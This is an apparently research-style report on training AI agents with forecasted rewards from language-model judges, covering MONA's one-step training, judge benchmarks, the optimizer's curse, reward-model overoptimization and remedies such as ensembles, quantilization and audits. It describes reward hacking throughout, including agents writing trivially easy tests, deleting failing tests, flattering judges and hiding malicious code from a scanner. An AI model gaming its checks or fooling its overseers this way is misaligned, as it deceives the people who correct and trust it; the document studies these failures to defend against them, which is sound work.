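The checklist scores that Chai and colleagues used for training came from a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that reads a description of the task and outputs a score. A developer can use such a judge on a new task without records of earlier runs, and it can score far more actions than people could. It is less clear whether the judge's forecasts are good enough to train on.

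### From prompt to reward

The judge's prompt usually contains the agent's goal, the history of the run and the proposed action. It can also include the state directly after the action, but nothing later. Farquhar and colleagues would let the agent add an explanation of why the action is a good idea, though they warn that this can make single-step reward hacks more likely. The agent could then earn approval for a poor action by arguing well for it.

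The designer has to turn the judge's answer into a number, which is simple if the answer is a probability. In the failing build example, if the judge gives a 70% chance that the agent will use the diagnosis well, finding the cause scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, compared with 3 for the patch.

Many judges score actions against written criteria instead. If rₖ is the score on criterion *k*, between 0 and 1, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion, the overall score is

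s = Σₖ wₖrₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Suppose the judge scores an action on the build by whether it helps locate the fault (weight 3) and whether it leaves the tests alone (weight 1). Finding the cause meets both criteria and scores 1. Patching meets only the second, so it scores 0.25. This ranking is right, but the scores aren't in the same units as the immediate rewards. Adding each action's score to its immediate reward gives 1 for finding the cause and 1.25 for patching, so the agent would patch. To make the agent find the cause instead, the designer has to multiply the judge's scores by more than 4/3.

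A judge can also compare two actions instead of giving each a number. If it prefers finding the cause in 80% of repeated comparisons, the formula for human preferences implies a score difference of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. But this difference depends on how consistently the judge prefers the action, and a judge can consistently prefer an action that is only slightly better. It is safer to have the judge compare the actions' total value, including their immediate effects, so that nobody needs to add an immediate reward afterwards.

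### The Test-driven Development experiment

In MONA's programming experiment, Test-driven Development, a copy of the agent's model judged the ten tests that the agent wrote for its own program. The judge was prompted to take the tests one at a time, work out the output the problem required, and compare it with the output the test expected. A test scored 1 if its input was allowed and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The judge's score was the average over the tests. In the prompt's example, where the problem is to add two numbers, a test that expects 5 + 2 to equal 7 scores 1 and a test that expects −1 + 2 to equal −1 scores 0.3, so the average is 0.65.

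Farquhar and colleagues multiplied the reward for the tests by 0.1. The agent then received a reward for the program equal to the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The length penalty was between 0.2 and 1 for typical programs.

The judge ignored how well the tests covered the problem, so easy tests could earn full marks. For example, one problem in the dataset is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. An agent could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, and a very short program that always answers "True" would pass them all. The table compares these tests with a thorough set. It uses invented results for the programs and omits a small bonus for writing the right number of tests.

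| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All isosceles | 0.1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, so the agent learns to write the easy tests, whereas one-step training compares 0.1 with 0.1 and gives the agent no reason to prefer them. The low weight on test scores does harm only in ordinary reinforcement learning, where ten tests with allowed inputs but wrong answers would lower the agent's reward by just 0.07. The agent could easily regain that if those tests made the program simpler. In one-step training, multiplying every test score by 0.1 does not change the ranking of the tests.

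The researchers trained agents on 649 problems and ran each method ten times. On separate tests, the programs from one-step training did much better than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, even though their measured reward was lower. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it. The length penalty also discouraged programs that list the expected answer to each test, because such programs are long.

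A crude judge with a known blind spot can therefore be good enough if later rewards don't train the agent to exploit it. But this judge hardly had to forecast anything. The researchers count its score as a foresight reward because correct tests serve the real goal indirectly.

In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post, a co-author adds that the judge had an advantage because only the agent was prompted to be a bad programmer. He still expects a less capable model could do the scoring, since a single test is easy to check.

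### Scoring single steps

Researchers have begun to build benchmarks that test how well language models judge harder steps. Each item in *ToolPRMBench* (2026) contains the history of a run with software tools, a correct action, and a plausible but wrong alternative. Larger and generally more capable models were better at picking the correct action. An earlier benchmark by Lù and colleagues (2025) covers only web agents and doesn't score single steps.

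*AgentProcessBench* (2026) compares the judgments of 20 language models with human labels for the steps of tool-using agents. Models that reason at length before answering did better than those that don't, and closed models did better than open ones. Many errors favoured the agent. Models could be biased towards positive labels and had trouble recognising neutral steps.

Overrating neutral steps matters because the agent can take them in place of useful ones. If the judge scores rereading an error message as highly as finding the cause, the reward gives the agent no incentive to move on to the repair.

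These benchmarks mainly test whether a judge can recognise a mistake or a wasted step. Choosing between two reasonable actions with different long-term values is harder. Neither the patch nor the search for the cause is a mistake, so a judge could do well on both benchmarks and still prefer the patch.

### Finished and unfinished runs

A judge can read the final code of a finished software repair, but to assess an unfinished one it also has to predict what the agent will do next. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared judges of finished and unfinished repairs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with tests that check whether a repair works.

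Their own judge compares several unfinished attempts at the same repair. It uses lessons from related tasks to write criteria for the current task and stage of work, then scores every attempt against those criteria. The agent then continues the most promising attempts. The table shows how often the chosen repair worked when there were eight attempts to choose from.

| How to choose | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
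|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Best judge of finished attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Forecasts with a 20-turn budget | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Forecasts with a 60-turn budget | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

With 60 turns, the forecasts closed about half the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. The comparison with judges of finished attempts isn't quite fair, because the forecasts also determined which attempts the agent continued. Still, the judge could often identify promising attempts. Yao and colleagues think early forecasts work because agents correct small errors but rarely abandon a wrong idea about the cause of a fault.

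They then used a judge's scores for training. A 9-billion-parameter model made several attempts at each task, and they stopped every attempt after 40 turns. The reward was the judge's score minus the average score for that group of attempts, and it did not depend on the final tests. This is one-step training on a judge's forecast if all 40 turns count as a single step.

Training on the judge's scores raised the model's success rate on test tasks from 44.5% to 51.6%. Training on complete attempts and their actual test results raised it to 49.7% and used about twice as much text. The 1.9-point difference is small, and the published error margins don't account for random variation between training runs, but the judge's scores were at least about as useful as actual test results.

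This is surprising, because the scores ranked only 60.9% of 21,938 pairs of attempts in the same order as the final results, and guessing would get 50%. Part of the explanation is that even a perfect forecaster would disagree with many results. Suppose one unfinished attempt has a 70% chance of success and another has a 50% chance. When only one of them succeeds, it is the better one in

0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 70%

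of cases. To measure a judge's accuracy properly, researchers would have to complete each attempt many times.

The experiment also loses some of MONA's protection. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria after comparing successful and failed attempts at the same tasks, so the criteria could reward a hack that had passed the tests, as a fitted forecaster can. Forty turns are also plenty for a multi-step hack, and the judge scores everything that happened in them, including results that the agent influenced.

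### Predicting the next result

An agent can also forecast its own actions. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained a coding agent to predict, before each action, whether the next check would pass and whether the command would run without an error. The agent also had to state whether it trusted the prediction. A correct trusted prediction earned α, and a wrong one cost

γ = αq\*/(1 − q\*)

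where q\* is a target accuracy. With a target of 80%, a wrong prediction costs four times as much as a correct one earns, so trusting a prediction has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Abstaining carried a fixed cost, which kept the agent from abstaining all the time.

The model's accuracy at predicting the next result rose from 44% to 69% during training. The trained model repaired 57.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 6.2 points more than a matched model trained without predictions. These rewards depend on observed results, so they aren't foresight rewards, and a judge that is only prompted isn't corrected in this way. Even after this training, almost a third of the predictions were wrong. This is a good reason to show a judge the state immediately after the action, so that it only has to forecast what comes later.

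### Forecasting public events

Language models have been forecasting public events for much longer, and they have improved quickly. In Metaculus's FutureEval series, bots answer the same questions as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
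|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The bots' performance also varied a lot, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

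People and bots compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in the spring of 2026 and an AI system came third. By August 20, a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September.

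In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Chai and colleagues found that people still had a small lead on 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.147 for the best model.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells human forecasts, argues that AI forecasts overreact when markets do, because they follow market prices, and that the questions are too short-term to support broad conclusions. The questions are indeed short-term; the 297 that Metaculus scored in the spring round of FutureEval resolved between January and May. Good Judgment also cites professionals' large margin of victory at Metaculus, but that margin had disappeared by the summer.

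### From public questions to an agent's next action

A judge can forecast well and still be useless for ranking actions. Suppose an agent works on two equally common kinds of build, and its repairs succeed 90% of the time on easy builds and 30% of the time on hard ones. A judge that predicts 90% for every repair on an easy build and 30% for every repair on a hard one is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often repairs succeed. Its average Brier score is 0.15, much better than the 0.24 for always predicting 60%. But it gives every action in a given build the same score, so the agent can't learn from it which repair to choose.

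Forecasting bots also have help that a judge of single steps lacks. They can look up news, market prices and other people's forecasts, but there is no market on whether an agent should read a log file next. If Good Judgment is right that much of the bots' accuracy comes from markets, judges of single steps won't have that advantage. A bot can spend a long time researching each of a few hundred questions, whereas a training run may need a score for millions of actions. Training also pushes an agent towards whatever its judge overrates, a problem that doesn't arise when a bot forecasts an election.

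### Ways to strengthen the judge

The simplest improvement is to let the judge reason for longer, which helped in *AgentProcessBench*. MONA's offline scoring leaves time for this.

Judges also do better when their criteria are well weighted and specific. In Yao and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol usually found useful criteria but often gave too much weight to minor ones. Adjusting only the weights to fit recorded results raised agreement with the final results from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 held-out pairs. The criteria also have to be specific enough to separate the candidates. With one earlier method, several attempts shared the top score in 57% of tasks for Nemotron and 89% for Qwen, so the judge often couldn't choose between them.

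Lessons from earlier runs can hurt performance if they come from a weaker model. In a test on 100 tasks, Qwen's success rate was 5 to 7 points lower when its judge used lessons from Nemotron's runs instead of Qwen's own. Lessons from Qwen, the stronger model, raised Nemotron's success rate by 1 or 2 points.

In the checklist of Chai and colleagues, the judge scores each stretch of a forecasting agent's research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping, with three criteria for each and 0 to 2 points per criterion. The reward is the average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. But if the stretch contains a serious violation, such as an invented fact, the reward is −1 whatever the other scores are. Each reward trains only the text in its own stretch, which is close to one-step training, but it measures how carefully the agent worked and not how useful the work will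 prove.

Debate between models is more ambitious. In the discussion of MONA, one reader imagines two models arguing for and against each action while a third judges. By his figures, an action takes about 10 tokens (short pieces of text) and a debate about 10,000, so judging takes a thousand times as much text as acting. If each debate covers a step of 100 such actions, the step size a MONA author recommends, the ratio falls to ten.

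The participant who proposed having people choose between two next steps after a debate also sketched how to train the models. A judge model learns to imitate people's choices, the debaters learn to convince the judge, and another model learns to produce rewards from the judge's scores. People keep taking part as the models improve, so the agent shouldn't learn actions that are obviously bad to a human. The debaters and the judge could be copies of the agent, unless that would lead them to collude.

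All this depends on people and debaters together being hard to fool. The participant thinks this is a safe assumption for agents that are below superhuman level and reason for fewer than a million tokens.

### Would the agent learn to look good?

The reader who imagined the debates also objected that the agent might learn to fool its judges by choosing actions that look good to them but don't help with real tasks. One of the MONA authors replied that a weak agent would mostly suffer from its judge's ordinary mistakes. If the judge approves a click on the wrong link, it sees the history at the next step and can approve going back. The agent would be somewhat slow but not useless, and a person or a single language model could judge an agent this weak without a debate. The participant who sketched the training scheme added that deceiving someone about one step is harder than deceiving them about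 the result of a task that took weeks.

This reply works for mistakes that soon become visible. It is less convincing when the judge consistently mistakes a superficial patch for a real repair, because the next few states would not reveal the error, and training would reinforce the patch whenever the agent tried it.

Another reader suggested comparing the trained agent with an overseer model that picks each action itself. The agent might learn to do what the overseer would have done. It might also find actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing, or useful actions the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

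The MONA author expected the last of these, because true performance rose during one-step training in both language-model experiments. But he acknowledged that the rewards also included feedback that didn't come from the judge, such as whether the code passed the tests. The experiments compared MONA only with ordinary reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether the agent learned to choose better actions than its judge would.

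## Systematic errors and the selection of overrated actions

A judge that mistakes one superficial fix for a real one will probably make the same mistake about the next. People and trained forecasters also have consistent biases, and how much harm these biases do depends on whether they affect all the available actions equally. Even an unbiased forecaster causes problems, because training favours whichever actions it happens to overrate.

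### Harmless errors and learned habits

Under one-step training, an error that is the same for every action in a state does no harm. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) makes the same point about picking the best of several outputs. If the score is the true reward plus a constant, stronger selection can't make the true result worse.

An overseer might also underrate all later benefits by the same proportion, counting them at a fraction *k* of their true worth. Patching the failing build then scores 1 + 2*k* and finding the cause scores 5*k*, so the agent patches only if *k* is below one third. Halving every later benefit would not change the choice here, but it could where the margin is narrower.

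Errors tied to a kind of action do the most damage. Suppose an overseer undervalues slow preparatory work, such as diagnosing faults or reading documentation, by 2.5 points every time. Finding the cause, which later yields 5 points, then scores only 2.5, while the patch scores 3. The error recurs in every build, so the agent learns a general habit of patching and earns 100 fewer points over 50 builds. Even if the agent sometimes finds the cause instead, one-step training doesn't credit that choice with the later 5 points.

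The overseer may not notice its error either, because the patches deliver exactly the 3 points forecast and the agent no longer takes the action that the overseer misjudged.

Wahi reports a case of the opposite error, where a language-model judge overrated a style of writing. The judge passed 23.1% of another model's explanations before a change to that model's prompt, and 80.0% after it. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before. This case involved no retraining, but one-step training on the judge's scores would reward the same vocabulary.

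Accidental errors average out in training if they change each time, as when a tired rater scores an action too low on Monday and too high on Tuesday. A trained forecaster usually gives the same input the same score, so its accidental errors persist just as a bias would. These errors may average zero over all actions, but the agent learns to choose actions with high scores, so it tends to favor the ones the forecaster overrates.

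### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They give a simple case with two options of equal value. Suppose an overseer independently overrates or underrates each of two equally good actions by 1 point, with equal probability. In three cases out of four, the overseer overrates at least one action, and the agent picks an overrated one. The chosen action is therefore overrated by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. If the two errors always have the same sign, the average falls to zero.

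Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the general proof. Let *b* be the action with the highest forecast and *a* the action that is really best. Then

Q̂(b) − Q(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − Q(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − Q(a)

The first inequality holds because *a* is worth at least as much as *b*, and the second because *b* has the higher forecast. The left side is the amount by which the forecast overrates the chosen action. If the forecasts are unbiased, the right side averages zero, so the left side averages zero or more.

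To see how large this amount can be, suppose *n* actions have the same true value and the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*. The largest error is below *zs* only if all *n* errors are, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The average of the largest error is therefore

s ∫ z · n Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(z) dz

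where φ is the standard bell curve.

| Number of actions | Average overrating of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |
| 100 | 2.51*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*s* |

The overrating does the agent no harm in this example, because all the actions are equally good; it can lose value only when they differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations, according to their published correction (Smith and Winkler 2007), up from 0.22 in the original paper. The best option is chosen 73% of the time. With a spacing of two standard deviations, it is chosen 92% of the time and the overrating falls to 0.21.

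Now suppose the true values of 100 actions also vary, with the same standard deviation *s* as the errors. Each forecast is a true value plus an error, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, and the action with the highest forecast appears to be about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.5*s* better than average. Since true values and errors vary equally, on average half of this lead is real, and the action is worth about 1.8*s* more than average. With perfect forecasts, the chosen action would be worth about 2.5*s* more than average. Choosing by the noisy forecasts therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain, even though they overstate the chosen action's advantage by a factor of two.

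### Shrinking forecasts towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with a measured amount of scepticism and move it towards the average. If true values and errors are independent and normal, the corrected forecast is

average + *w* × (forecast − average), where *w* = Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

In the example with 100 actions, *w* is one half, so the correction reduces an apparent lead of 3.5*s* to 1.8*s*. The corrected figure is the action's expected value given its forecast. Learning that the action won the comparison doesn't change that expectation, so the winner is no longer overrated on average.

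Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probabilities. An overseer can estimate the size of the errors by having independent forecasters score the same actions, but this misses any errors the forecasters share.

If *w* is the same for every action, shrinking doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so an agent that learns from the forecasts alone will make the same choices as before. Shrinking can change a choice in two situations.

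In the first, some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have an average of 3 and a variance of 1. A familiar repair has a forecast of 4 with an error variance of 0.25, so *w* is 0.8 and the corrected forecast is 3.8. An unusual repair has a forecast of 5 with an error variance of 3, so *w* is 0.25 and the corrected forecast is 3.5. The familiar repair is now the better choice. (This kind of caution has its own costs when an action is new.)

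In the second case, the agent weighs the forecast against an immediate reward. Suppose rewriting the build script has no immediate reward and a forecast later value of 3.5, while the patch has an immediate reward of 1 and a forecast later value of 2. The rewrite then has the higher total, 3.5 to 3. If later values average 2 and *w* is one half, the rewrite's forecast shrinks to 2.75 and the patch's stays at 2, so the patch has the higher total, 3 to 2.75. An overseer who doesn't shrink noisy forecasts will therefore favour speculative long-term benefits over certain immediate ones.

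### The same effect in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning researchers met this effect more than a decade before it had its name. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves its estimate of each action's value towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that taking the highest of several noisy estimates makes the result too high on average. With *n* equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the average excess before discounting is

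ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, this excess is two thirds of ε. It then enters the estimate for the previous state, where the algorithm takes another maximum. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that an agent with five actions, a goal 60 steps away and a reward of 1 for reaching it should fail if ε exceeds about 0.009. In some of their simulated robot experiments, the learned values were too high by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1.

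van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, gave a striking example with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at more than $20. His solution keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience. One set picks the best-looking action and the other supplies its value. An accidental error that made an action look good in the first set is unlikely to recur in the second, so the overestimation disappears, though the method sometimes underestimates instead.

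Errors don't build up this way in one-step training, because the forecast for one step never enters the reward for another. But they do if the overseer calculates each forecast from the highest forecast at the next step.

### Over-optimization of reward models

A reward model can overrate answers in much the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as an agent gets better at satisfying a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model's replies to score well on the smaller models. Each reply received one score, so this was one-step training, with a whole reply as the step.

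The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the agent's behaviour has moved from where it started. When the agent simply generated *n* replies and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

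d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance.

The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall. With independent, normal errors, the shrinkage formula implies that a reply with a higher score is always better on average, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, so the errors are again tied to a kind of action. For example, the model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training data but stops being true when answers become very long.

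Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional data helps by repeating the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. They recommend letting the KL divergence grow no faster than log M, because optimizing further exploits the reward model's errors. They also conclude that optimizing a reward model resembles using noisy comparisons to pick from a set of independent normal variables, which is almost the situation Smith and Winkler described. However, they only selected or reweighted existing replies, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual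 training for later.

### Why training selects harder than a single choice

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to show the difference. A model can give three outputs:

| Output | Initial probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

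The score looks informative because it ranks the two common outputs correctly. If the model generates four outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, it keeps the overrated output only when that output is among the four, which happens 8% of the time.

Suppose developers now train the model to imitate its own winners and repeat the procedure. In the second round, each of the four candidates is already the best of four, so the winner is the best of 16. The third round gives the best of 64 and the fourth the best of 256.

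| Rounds | Share of overrated outputs | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

True quality rises and then falls while the score keeps rising, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Ten such rounds would need only 40 samples per task but would select as strongly as a single choice among a million outputs. Real training is less tidy, but it can also generalize. A model that has learned that a phrase earns a high score can use it in situations where it never would have before.

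Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the agent much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* does. For a given score from the reward model, though, the two methods gave similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to do more harm for each point of score gained, but the danger is that training can easily continue long past the peak.

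### Rare, large errors

The standard deviation of a forecaster's errors poorly predicts how it will perform under strong selection. For example, two forecasters' errors can both have a standard deviation of 1, equal to that of the true values, even if one forecaster's errors are normally distributed and the other is exact except that it overrates one action in 10,000 by 100 points.

If an agent picks the highest-rated of 10 actions, it does better with the mostly exact forecaster, whose top choice is worth about 1.5 above average, compared with 1.1 for the normal forecaster. If it picks from 100,000, the normal forecaster's top choice is worth about 3.1. The mostly exact forecaster almost certainly overrates some of those actions wildly, about ten on average, and its top choice is still worth only about 1.5. Testing on small samples would therefore favour the forecaster that does worse when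 there are many actions to choose from.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.) An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as scores rise, the expected true value of the actions approaches the overall average, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, stronger selection keeps finding better actions.

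A penalty on KL divergence, the usual way to keep an agent close to its original behaviour, doesn't solve this. An agent can take an enormously overrated action very occasionally, which hardly changes its overall behaviour but raises its average score a great deal.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But they think the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. In one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is lowest, so selecting for a high score pushes the true value towards its minimum instead of its average.

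### Cautious ensembles

One remedy is to train several forecasters and use their lowest forecast, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three forecasters score a patch at 2, 3 and 7, the average is 4 but the lowest is 2. When the reward is the lowest forecast, an agent is rewarded too highly for an action only if every forecaster overrates it.

Taking the lowest of several forecasts works against accidental errors. If each of five forecasters has an independent 10% chance of badly overrating an action, all five will do so once in 100,000 cases. But if they all learned from an overseer who undervalues preparatory work, they will agree that it is worth little, and taking the lowest forecast makes the problem slightly worse. Consistent with this, the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, says that ensembles of reward models mitigate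 reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Choudhury's ensemble for household tasks also failed to expose the overrated actions, because all its predictions rose together.

### Limited selection

Another remedy is to limit how strongly the agent selects for high forecasts, so that errors don't dominate its choice. In quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2015, the agent ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by their forecasts and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*. Each action is then at most 1/*q* times as likely as under the trusted policy, so if that policy is sufficiently unlikely to do something disastrous, the agent is unlikely to as well.

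In the example with three outputs, the top half consists of the overrated output (2%) and most of the good ones (48%). Choosing at random from the top half gives an average quality of 0.88, which is higher than in any round of training. Choosing from the top tenth gives 0.80, and choosing from the top 2% always gives the overrated output. The right fraction depends on how common bad errors are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

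The protection also weakens over many steps. With *q* at one half, any single action can become at most twice as likely, but a sequence of ten actions can become up to 1,024 times as likely. Limited selection also reduces the effect of an overseer's consistent errors without removing it. For example, an agent that learns from an overseer who undervalues preparation will still prepare less than the trusted policy did.

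Best-of-*n* with a fixed *n* limits selection in a similar way, since no output can become more than *n* times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-*n* avoids the severe failures that heavy tails can cause under a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect on gold scores as stopping training early.

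### Fresh forecasts

An overseer can also collect new forecasts as the agent changes. In the three-output example, the overrated output would appear in 2% of the data for a reward model trained at the start. After two rounds it would appear in 28%, and the model would have a much better chance of learning that the output is poor.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers split the same total distance *d* into *k* equal parts and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

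βd log k

Going from one reward model to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

Fresh forecasts correct overrating better than underrating. An agent keeps taking an overrated action, so the overseer can keep reconsidering it. But if the agent has stopped taking an underrated action, such as finding causes, the new data contain no examples of it. The overseer would have to request some, for instance by having the agent or an engineer take a few low-scoring actions. Even then, an overseer who still undervalues preparation will underrate finding causes again.

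### Audits that stay out of the reward

Only evidence from outside the forecasts can reveal an error that every forecaster shares. An overseer could let a random sample of runs continue to the end, have people inspect the results, and compare them with the forecasts for each kind of action. The overseer would not use these results as rewards. Van Hasselt's method follows the same logic, using one set of data to choose the action and another to evaluate it.

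The sample has to include actions that the agent would not have chosen, or the audit will miss undervalued work. Choosing actions at random also avoids mistaking the optimizer's curse for systematic error. Because of the curse, the actions the agent prefers will tend to turn out worse than forecast even if the forecaster has no systematic error, whereas randomly chosen actions should match unbiased forecasts on average. The number of runs needn't be large. If results vary around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 points, auditing 32 cases each of patching and preparation is enough to estimate the difference in average error to within about 1 point, with 95% confidence, and so to detect an undervaluation of 2.5 points.

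Feeding the audit results back into training can undo the protection that one-step training gives. In the build with the rearranged test file, an engineer scores the rearrangement at about 1, while the recorded runs average 5.5 because in half of them the agent later deletes the failing test. If the audit relied on the automatic checks, the engineer would appear to undervalue rearranging files. A developer who raised the forecast to match would teach the agent the first step of the hack. Careful human inspection makes this less likely, but the agent may also have influenced what the inspectors see.

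The audit can also stop working as a warning. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious code, which a scanner detects. If ordinary reinforcement learning then penalises detection, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

Developers can leak audit results into training without using them as rewards. If a team tries ten equally good versions of a forecaster and keeps the one with the best audit result, that result will be about 1.5 standard deviations too good, by the same arithmetic as before. The team has also selected the forecaster by outcomes, so a version that happens to favour a hack may be the one it keeps.

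If an audit shows that the forecasts were wrong, it is safer to pause training and find out why. If inspectors can explain how diagnosing faults prevented later failures, the overseer can give raters that explanation and ask them to score the actions again. A benefit that nobody can explain should stay out of the forecast, even if the audit shows it clearly. The team then needs new audit cases to check the revised forecasts, because the old cases have already influenced those forecasts.

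## Errors that agent and overseer share

An agent usually proposes an action because it expects the action to work. When that expectation is wrong, an overseer built from the same base model may make the same mistake for the same reason. For example, the base model may have learned from many forum posts that clearing the cache fixes a failed build. The agent then proposes clearing the cache for a build that failed for some other reason, and the overseer gives the proposal a high score. An unrelated overseer would also make mistakes, but it would be less likely to make this one.

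### How correlation favours bad proposals

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions that all have the same true value. The agent and the overseer both misjudge these actions, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r (here a correlation, not a reward). The agent proposes the action it overrates most, which by the optimizer's curse it overrates by about 2.5. With errors of this kind, the overseer's average error on an action is r times the agent's, so the overseer overrates the proposal by

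2.5 × r

on average. The rest of the overseer's error has nothing to do with the agent and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Average overrating by the overseer | Chance of overrating the proposal by 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | over 99% |

In the failing build, patching is worth 3 and finding the cause is worth 5. If the agent overrates the patch by 2.5 and the overseer correctly scores finding the cause at 5, the overseer scores the patch at 3 + 2.5r on average, which is above 5 when r is above 0.8.

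An independent overseer has this advantage only while the agent's errors determine which action the agent proposes. Once training selects for high scores from the overseer, the overseer overrates the highest-scoring of the 100 actions by about 2.5 on average, regardless of r.

Independence therefore delays the problem without removing it. In the earlier example of repeated best-of-four training, the overrated output rose from 2% to 73% of the agent's outputs in three rounds. An agent that shares the overseer's error might produce that output 28% of the time before any training, and one round would raise that to 73%.

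### Do different models make the same mistakes?

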